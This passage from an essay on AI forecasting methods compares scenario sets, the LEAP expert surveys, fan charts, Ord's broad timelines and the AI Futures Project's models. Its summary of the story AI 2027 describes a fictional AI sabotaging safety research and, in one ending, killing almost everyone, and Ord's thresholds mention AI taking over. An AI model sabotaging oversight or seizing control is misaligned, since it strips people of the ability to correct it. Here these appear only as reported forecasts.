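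Triggers are useful only if people agree how to measure them. At the current pace, METR's time horizon will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, but reaching that mark on a benchmark is easier than managing a real project. The research trigger is even vaguer. OpenAI estimates that its agents could already complete almost half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, but whether that amounts to almost half of AI research depends on how much of that research consists of such short tasks.

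### Objections

Planners can ignore probabilities only if one plan suits every scenario. Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to succeed in some scenarios and fail in others. If that's right, planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely. Even following the advice to prepare for "plausible" scenarios requires a rough judgement of probability, because money spent on one danger can't be spent on another.

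If a scenario set comes without probabilities, its users will supply their own. When the British health department adapted the government's scenarios, it kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two slow ones. It explained that it did not doubt advanced AI would exist, and that its main question was how the health system would use it. That may be a reasonable assumption, but if a health plan depends on savings from AI, the most useful test is a future in which the savings never arrive. Slow Burn, one of the dropped scenarios, was the closest to that.

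Readers may also treat the middle scenario as the forecast. In the British set, this would be Augmented Growth, which is third of the five and has the highest scores for security and cooperation. The Government Office for Science added it to balance the risks in the other scenarios with more opportunities, so its position doesn't indicate how likely it is. The OECD has four scenarios, so no single middle one, but it reports that the experts' expectations for 2030 matched "Slows" and "Continues". It does not report how strongly the experts favoured these outcomes.

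A small set also can't show how much of the future it covers. In the first British set, one scenario combined very capable AI with little use of it, and another combined it with good safety. Neither combination is in the 2026 set, where the only scenario with the highest capability score has the lowest security score. The Government Office for Science accepts that capable AI could coexist with low adoption, for example because of legal barriers or restricted access. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and the five stories don't indicate how likely the real outcome is to resemble one of them, whereas a fan chart gives the chance of an outcome outside its bands.

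Sarma and colleagues see some use for probabilities, but they want more conditional forecasts, such as how AI progress would change under different levels of investment. Officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learn little about whether their own decisions would change that chance. Without any probabilities, forecasters also have to rewrite a scenario set to reflect new evidence. The rapid progress of 2026 makes a stall at the level of 2025 far less likely than it seemed when the OECD published its scenarios, but the stall is still one of the set's four plausible futures.

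## Giving scenarios probabilities and a fan each

If each scenario in a set has a probability, forecasters can update the set as evidence comes in, and a fan around each path can show what the scenario leaves uncertain. But for the probabilities to make sense, the scenarios must exclude one another, so that no future counts twice, and together cover every possible future, so that the total is 100%. People must also be able to tell afterwards which scenario came true, or nobody can check the forecast.

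The British scenarios would not meet the first of these conditions, because the real future could mix elements of all five. Dividing the range of one measured quantity meets all three, as when population forecasters sorted simulated futures into thirds by fertility. An AI forecaster could ask whether the longest time horizon at the end of 2030 will be below 100 hours, between 100 and 10,000 hours, or higher. These categories are easy to score, but they describe only one feature of the future.

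Even a scenario with detailed numbers needs a range of outcomes before it can usefully be given a probability. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, modelled modest, substantial and extreme economic change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic isn't saying which future is more likely. To do so, it would first have to choose a range for each scenario, because growth of exactly 15% is almost certain not to happen, while growth above 8% might be likely enough to plan for.

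### The LEAP scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get probabilities for detailed scenarios from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

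One question in the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a related study that uses the same labels, summarises the three futures roughly as follows.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
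| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's salary for the same time.

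Respondents had to consider which of the three scenarios would be the "best matching" one. This wording makes the scenarios exclusive and exhaustive, since any future must be closest to one of them. The institute planned to have the panelists themselves judge in 2030 which scenario matched best. Murphy and colleagues first reported that experts on average gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and a 28% chance to slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. They used averages because the medians for three categories need not add up to 100%.

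### The dispute over the question

Within days, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario described very fast progress. In it, AI can compose a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's release, and can plan and book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Bouchard considered this close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Murphy and colleagues had described the same scenario as a plateau near current levels.

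One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, that adding more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. That last point answers the charge of excessive optimism, but if experts disagree about whether AI has reached a level today, they may also disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

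Events have since supported the author on software. AI now has a time horizon of 27 hours on benchmark tasks, so it has passed the slow scenario's mark, success at half of all eight-hour jobs, four years early. However, OpenAI's agents still fail at most real research tasks of four to eight hours. Bouchard may still be right about robots, and points out that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. A future with excellent software and clumsy robots has to go under one scenario label, and two people who agree on every fact about it could choose different labels.

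Under the "best matching" wording, a world only slightly closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one counts as rapid, even if AI never writes a prize-worthy novel. The chance that the rapid scenario is the closest match is therefore higher than the chance that its description comes true. The author accepted this point and agreed to add the qualification.

Bouchard's most damaging objection was that the survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard compared this to asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should expect nearly all of them to say yes, because they will know by then whether it happened.

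For AI, the answer also depends on how well the panel will recognise rapid progress. Let $p$ be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and $b$ the share who would choose it if it did not. The expected share is

$$pa + (1-p)\,b.$$

With $p$ at 10%, $a$ at 80% and $b$ at 15%, the expected share is 21.5%. A respondent with these beliefs who gave the most likely share would answer 15%, and one who misread the question as asking for a probability would answer 10%. The published average mixes whichever of these answers people gave, and nobody can recover their beliefs from it.

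The author defended asking about the panel's verdict, saying that the institute can score the answers and so reward accuracy. The institute nevertheless corrected the report in early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, now has the same wording.

Bouchard also worried that labelling an ambitious future "slow" would pull people's expectations upward. In an earlier survey by the institute, presentation changed the answers greatly. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds next to examples of rare events. The author thought this was mainly a difficulty with very small probabilities, and said LEAP was running its own tests of wording. Measuring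 the label's effect on these results would require a second version of the scenario question, with different labels or a slower lowest scenario.

Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities that add up to 100%, but each was still the probability that an expert panel would consider that scenario the best match. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

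| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These averages are better estimates of what people believed than LEAP's first result, but individual answers varied widely. The middle half of the AI experts' answers for the slow scenario ran from 16.5% to 60%.

### How the panel's forecasts have changed

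In spring 2026, LEAP avoided the earlier confusion by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert answered 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

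The panel had also come to expect AI to be somewhat more important. The institute asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

The same survey asked for forecasts of a stricter time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Those medians imply a doubling about every seven months for the rest of 2026, then about every three years. They come from separate questions, so no single expert need have held both views, but the panel clearly did not expect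 the recent pace to continue.

METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos before the survey closed. Another forecast had been overtaken a few months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gave median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 for the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey ended. The set has only 15 problems, so the difference between the two scores is about three problems. Still, both forecasts were too low, which is a reason to suspect that the panel gives too little weight to its faster scenarios.

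### A fan for each scenario

Suppose a forecaster expects time horizons to grow by 0.5 doublings a year in a slow scenario, 3 in a moderate one and 5 in a rapid one. Within each scenario, shocks give total growth over four years a standard deviation of 2 doublings.

| Scenario | Probability | Mean growth after four years | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 2 doublings | −0.6 to 4.6 |
| Moderate | 50% | 12 doublings | 9.4 to 14.6 |
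| Rapid | 30% | 20 doublings | 17.4 to 22.6 |

To combine the scenarios, the forecaster weights each mean by its probability, which gives 12.4 doublings. If $X$ is growth after four years and $S$ is the scenario, the total variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = E[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid S)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[X \mid S]).$$

The first term is the average variance inside the scenarios, which is $2^2 = 4$. The other is the variance between their means:

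$$0.2\,(2-12.4)^2 + 0.5\,(12-12.4)^2 + 0.3\,(20-12.4)^2 = 39.0.$$

The total is 43.0, and 91% of it comes from not knowing which scenario will happen.

A single fan would hide the gap between the slow and moderate scenarios. The forecaster thinks growth of around 7 doublings is very unlikely, because it is too much for the slow scenario and too little for the moderate one. The chance of growth between 6 and 8 doublings is only 1.5%, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 8.7%, nearly six times as high. A fan drawn from exact percentiles would have the correct total probability in each band but would still hide the gap. For instance, the band between the 20th and 30th percentiles runs from 6.7 to 10.3 doublings in one colour, although most of its probability lies near the top. With a separate fan for each scenario, readers can see that 7 doublings lies outside all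 three 80% ranges.

Separate fans also make it easier to update the scenario probabilities after a surprising first year. Suppose the spread inside each scenario comes from independent yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 1 doubling, and the first year brings 4 doublings instead of the expected 3.1. That is one standard deviation above the moderate scenario's rate and one below the rapid scenario's, so it favours neither over the other. But it is 3.5 standard deviations above the slow scenario's rate, which cuts that scenario's probability from 20% to about 0.1% and raises the moderate scenario's to 62% and the rapid scenario's to 37%.

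Expected growth in each later year therefore rises from 3.1 doublings to 3.75, and the forecast for year four rises from 12.4 doublings to 15.2. Treating the surprise as an accident would raise the year-four forecast only to 13.3, for a horizon about a quarter as long as 15.2 doublings would give, while assuming 4 doublings every year would raise it to 16. The probabilities and the fans together determine how much of the surprise to treat as lasting.

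However, the gap around 7 doublings is justified only if growth is likely to be close to one of the three rates. A forecaster who chose the rates for convenience has no reason to think that 1.75 doublings a year, halfway between slow and moderate, is almost impossible. And if growth continued at exactly 4 doublings a year, the forecaster would keep giving the same two scenarios probabilities of 62% and 37% indefinitely, because the set has no scenario between them. Separate fans are most useful when the scenarios differ in some real way, such as whether AI can automate most of its own research.

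The same formula applies to a forecast pooled from many people, with each forecaster in place of a scenario. Across LEAP's early questions, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. A pooled fan shows only the combined width, so readers can't tell whether confident experts disagree or the experts all lack evidence, and these call for different research.

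Karger and colleagues give a real example of a fan for one scenario. Their economists' median forecast for US growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. In the rapid scenario, the median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.2% and 5.5%, so even very capable AI might coincide with a weak economy. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, the 80% range was 0.7% to 4.6% overall and 1.2% to 6.4% in the rapid scenario. The scenarios divide futures by AI's abilities, but the fans show economic growth, which also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, so there is no gap like the one in the worked example. Most of the experts' disagreement about the economy was likewise about the effects of capable AI rather than how soon it would arrive.

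The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the scenarios to forecast harm. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The paper also gives forecasts for several dates of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

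| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The two paths already differ in 2026, although the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the experts evidently thought that rapid progress, if it came, would begin early and last. High losses in 2026 would then be some evidence for the rapid scenario and a reason to expect higher losses in 2031. The institute gives a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid, but nobody can calculate how strong the evidence from the 2026 losses would be without a full fan for each year.

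### Forecasts tied to a driver

LEAP's scenarios describe what AI will be able to do, so they don't distinguish rapid progress caused by huge investment from rapid progress caused by AI's own research. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that linked the forecast to one of these causes. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, and how their answers would change if AI turned out to be good at AI research.

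The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. It is how many times more compute developers would have needed to match a new model using the algorithms of an earlier date. If a model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has increased fourfold. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

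The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought methods for improving a model after its initial training were the part most likely to accelerate, and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose only to 20.5% but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

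The size of each change depends partly on how surprising the evidence would be. If $A$ is the acceleration and $E$ is AI's success at month-long research, then

$$P(A) \ge P(A \mid E)\,P(E).$$

If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's beliefs, $P(E)$ is at most 0.08/0.18, or 44%, so they must have considered success at such projects less likely than not. The experts barely changed their forecast, perhaps because they already expected AI to succeed or because they doubted that success would make much difference. METR reports that neither group would learn much from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, since many respondents already expected such scores by 2027. Under a stronger condition, that an expert panel agrees AI can replace human researchers, the experts thought acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

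Superforecasters and experts agreed about the driver but disagreed about its consequences. The survey also covered extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median superforecaster gave every event a probability below 0.5%, while the median expert gave every one a probability above 18%. This gap did not close even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

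The survey had only 18 respondents, so its results are suggestive at best. Answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and one or two more people could have shifted a median substantially. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some respondents seem to have understood the definitions differently. METR's later study of Anthropic can't establish whether the forecast was right either, because it used a later baseline and covered one company.

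Even a large, careful survey of this kind would not show that automated research causes faster progress. AI might succeed at month-long projects because other improvements had already sped up progress. Karger and colleagues similarly note that the worlds in their rapid and slow AI progress scenarios would probably differ in other ways too. But unlike a single wide fan, this kind of forecast gives people something to watch for. If AI passes the test, a superforecaster from the pilot has a reason to expect faster growth in later years.

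### Broad distributions over arrival dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recommends that most people who argue about whether transformative AI will come soon or late instead spread their probability over a very wide range of dates. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, since that would mean giving very little weight to the views of equally capable experts. Many people known for a single date also have broad distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of intellectual work, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time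 after 2050. That is much wider than the three to five years or so that most people would imagine on hearing "four years".

A broad distribution also changes plans. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five. Five years is roughly how long a book takes to be written and have an effect, so a book that would be useless once transformative AI arrives still keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord also wants governments to do much more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready.

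One objection is that Ord's distribution combines dates for different events. Ord gives three examples of the threshold for transformative AI: AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could happen many years apart, and in any order. Suppose a forecaster expects one event around 2035 and another around 2045, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. Mixing the two distributions equally gives a standard deviation of 5.8 years, since the variance is $3^2 + 5^2 = 34$. Almost three-quarters of that variance would come from not having decided which event to forecast.

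Ord accepts that vague thresholds add uncertainty, and uses a narrower definition for the 2038 median, which requires AI that could take over and would also be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. But much of the case for breadth doesn't depend on vague thresholds. Ord cites 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who all predicted when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed greatly, and each distribution was wide. The objection is therefore a reason to make a separate distribution for each event, and each of those could still be broad.

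Ord also describes how the world might differ depending on when transformative AI arrives. If it comes in 2028, today's leading companies will probably still be in front. By 2035, a collapse in investment could have ruined some of them, China might lead in chips, and a war over Taiwan could have cut off the West's main chip supply. These sketches are like small scenarios for different parts of the distribution, and some include causes of delay.

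The distribution doesn't include the causes of an early or late arrival. On Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term and 35% during the next. If the current term ends without it, the chance for the next rises to 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49%. That calculation uses only the fact that the event hasn't happened yet. By then, people would also know whether AI had been improving quickly or slowly, but the distribution doesn't show how to adjust the forecast for that.

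For example, two forecasters could both expect AI to reach some threshold in 2 to 10 years. One is sure that time horizons will double 3 times a year but thinks the threshold could be anywhere from 6 to 30 doublings away. The other is sure that the threshold is 12 doublings away but thinks time horizons could grow at a constant rate of anywhere from 1.2 to 6 doublings a year. If time horizons double 3 times in the first year, the forecaster who was unsure of the threshold learns nothing new about when AI will reach it, while the one who was unsure of the rate now knows that it will take exactly three more years.

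## Simulated paths and a written story: the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, publishes both a detailed story about the future of AI and probability distributions for some of the same events. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier story in 2021 that followed AI year by year to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander thought that a reader who didn't notice the story's date could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he rewrote the group's next story, *AI 2027*, to make it more engaging.

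### The story and its year

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI gradually takes over AI research. By early 2026, AI software improves 1.5 times as fast with AI's help as it would with people working alone. In early 2027, AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it far surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain continues at full speed, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and manages to give its AI acceptable goals, though it can't be sure it has succeeded.

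Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team tried to choose the most likely course for the main developments but had to fill in details that were each unlikely. Lifland put the chance of an AI having the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. The team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem too confident.

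When the team began writing *AI 2027* in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of AGI was 2027. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), his median had moved to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* was published, and Lifland's was 2031. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. It could be so and still fall before both medians because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not much before it. The 2027 in the title was therefore close to a mode.

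The numerical forecasts that the group published with the story influenced it to different degrees. The team made its compute forecasts early and used them in the plot. Its forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast AI would improve afterwards, came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. Lifland says these later forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning. Agreement between the story and the numerical forecasts is therefore weak evidence for either.

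The AI Futures Project also trusted some parts of the story more than others. Its role-playing exercise starts in April 2027 of the story, which the group's *About Us* describes as the last point that feels close to a robust prediction. After that, governments might take extreme measures, and different groups of players have produced very different endings.

### How the model makes a path

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a new way to calculate the distributions. The model starts with forecasts of the leading AI company's compute and human workforce. It multiplies compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. Effective compute determines how much of the company's coding its AI can do, as well as the AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

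Automated coding lets the company prepare experiments faster, and better research taste helps it learn more from each one. Experiments also need compute, so faster coding brings smaller and smaller gains. AI-assisted research creates a feedback loop because it raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the calculation then repeats with more capable AI.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the model's 33 parameters to 8, which makes the feedback easier to see. If $S$ is software efficiency, $C$ compute, $L$ human labour and $f$ the share of research tasks that AI can do, then

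$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,[\log(CS) - \log E]\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and compute, and $\beta$ sets how much harder software becomes to improve. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, $v$ sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before.

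When AI can do 99% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 1%, so each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour. But at the midpoints of METR's ranges, $\alpha$ is only about 0.2, so software improves less than three times as fast as it would with no automation. Diminishing returns also slow growth. With $\beta$ at its midpoint of 0.65, each doubling of software efficiency cuts its growth rate by about 36% unless compute, labour or automation offsets this.

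The AI Futures Model allows for complete automation, which METR's version does not, and records when a path reaches several milestones.

| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, with the taste of the best human researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
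| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional |

To turn one path into a distribution, the forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain parameter. A computer draws a value for each parameter, calculates the path, and records the date of each milestone. After many runs, the share of paths that have reached a milestone by some date is the probability of its arriving by then. The levels the paths have reached on that date give one vertical slice of a fan chart. METR drew 40 such paths with its simpler model, and the median path reached 99% automation of AI research in 2032.

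### Why a fast run stays fast

Each run of the AI Futures Model keeps the parameter values drawn at the start. One sign of this is that Lifland and colleagues separately report the arrival date with every parameter at its median. One set of values gives one date, so chance enters through the initial draw, not through new shocks each year.

Growth can still change speed during a run, for instance when investment in compute slows or AI begins to do more of the research. But the parameters and input forecasts determine these changes. A run with unusually effective automation gets ahead and tends to pull further ahead, much like the paths in the earlier example of an unknown constant rate. The simulated paths show this pattern, but someone who saw only the fan couldn't tell it from a random walk.

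Runs in which AI reached a coding milestone early were also more likely to allow rapid progress later. In 17% of all runs, research taste alone could create a very strong feedback loop once AI had automated its own research, with each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed taking less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. This was true of 35% of the runs in which AI became a superhuman coder (slightly stronger than an Automated Coder) in 2027. The link is partly because the same parameters affect automation before and after the milestone. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assumed that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste.

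Kokotajlo is not convinced that slow early progress is a good reason to expect slow progress later. If AI takes longer to automate coding, companies will have built up far more compute by then, so AI could then improve extremely fast.

Fixed parameters may also make surprises look more informative than they are. Kokotajlo has wondered whether the model should include a yearly chance that a new approach to AI changes the slope of the trend. Such a discovery would arrive unpredictably but have lasting effects. A fast year would be strong evidence about later growth if the discovery caused it, but weak evidence if it came before the discovery. To model this, the simulations would have to let the rate change partway through a run.

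Running a model many times cannot reveal mistakes in the equations that every run uses. With Lifland's parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the simpler of the two model versions published with *AI 2027*. About two years of the difference came from assuming that partly automated research has less effect. Changed parameter estimates, slower growth of compute and labour, and the need for compute in experiments each added about one year. The new model gave only a 9% chance that AI would reach the milestone before the old model's median date. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that these modelling improvements changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

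The forecasters therefore adjust the results by judgement. In December, Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages, and put the 90th percentile at 2085. Halstead later reweighted the simulated runs, so that early automation became less likely overall. Reweighting whole runs preserves the events and causes that lead to each final date, which would be lost if only the dates were moved.

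### When the press compared a mode with a median

*The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other newspapers covered the December model by reporting that the forecasters had delayed their prediction, and compared the story's date of 2027 with dates from the new model. This comparison was mistaken because 2027 was a mode, while the new dates came from a run with every parameter at its median. Several articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a result that used Lifland's parameters, which were then the default on the model's website.

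Lifland and colleagues published a correction in January 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had become later, by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland if we take the older medians to mean the middle of the year. Comparing Kokotajlo's new median with 2027, the year in the scenario's title, instead of with his old median makes the delay look about a year longer.

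A run with median parameters need not give the median date. Suppose AGI requires both better algorithms and more chips, and each independently has a 50% chance of being ready by 2030. A run that sets both to their median dates gives AGI in 2030, but there is only a 25% chance that both will be ready by then, so the median date for AGI is later.

Some articles also implied that the group had been confident about 2027, which it had repeatedly denied. The group was partly responsible for the confusion because it had put a modal year in its scenario's title and, as Lifland and colleagues admit, hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

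### Three ways to anchor the forecast

The model can calculate how quickly effective compute grows, but it also needs an estimate of how much an Automated Coder requires. The group first based this estimate on METR's time horizons, which required guessing how long a horizon an Automated Coder would have and whether each doubling would be easier than the last. METR found that changing the assumption about doublings alone could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reported that assuming a steady exponential trend, with the other parameters unchanged, delayed it by five years to 2034.

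*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives. One uses coding speed-up, meaning how much faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI. The other uses the leading AI company's annual revenue. It extrapolates the relationship between revenue and AI capability to a guess at what such a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, and 15 points is about a year's progress at the current pace. The forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed growth of five to seven times a year.

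Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods, and the model combines the results into one distribution. They gave coding speed-up the most weight because they had a clearer idea of how much an Automated Coder would speed up coding than of its time horizon or revenue. They also expected the trend in speed-up to stay closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure, and revenue is the least direct evidence about coding.

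A simple version of the speed-up method needs only three numbers. If AI makes engineers $u$ times as fast, then $u - 1$ is the gain over working without AI, and the method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. With a speed-up of $u_0$ today, $u^*$ at the milestone and a doubling time of $d$ months, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubling every 5 months. The gain would need 4.25 doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months. An Automated Coder would then arrive around May 2028, counting from the August update.

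The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Changing one at a time gives quite different waits.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 13 |
| Milestone needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |

The low figure for today's speed-up comes from a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. An earlier survey there gave 1.25, so the gain apparently grew twelvefold in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend.

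Lifland and colleagues argue that staff who always exaggerate to the same degree would not distort the growth rate much. However, the earlier survey figure was a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean, so some of the increase may come from the change in group and statistic. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for other researchers who thought growth was slower.

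The formula also shows how a surprise changes the forecast. Suppose the gain quadruples to 4 in the first five months instead of doubling, which leaves 2.25 doublings to go. A forecaster who attributes the extra doubling to chance keeps the five-month doubling time and expects to wait another 11 months. One who concludes that the gain doubles every two and a half months expects to wait less than six months.

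In the full model, the speed-up eventually departs from this formula. The doubling time shortens as fewer coding tasks remain that AI cannot do, and it also changes with compute and labour. One reader objected that speeding up human coders, even by a large factor, doesn't prove that AI can work without them. The full model partly addresses this by calculating when AI could do the whole range of coding tasks, but the simple version relies on a guess that AI reaches this point at a speed-up of 20.

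All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the dates because he chose the inputs before seeing the results. But the methods use the same forecasts of compute and labour and the same account of how research improves software, so an error in any of these would shift all three dates. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland saw results from the simple version before choosing some inputs.

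In the August update, the group also decided to forecast only what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The supporting material had implied that the dates allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but some members had assumed there would be none. This conditional forecast is useful for deciding whether to slow AI down, but it does not predict when the milestones will arrive. Halstead gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 on this condition. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will delay it past that date would lower the overall probability to about 42%.

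### Grading the story against events

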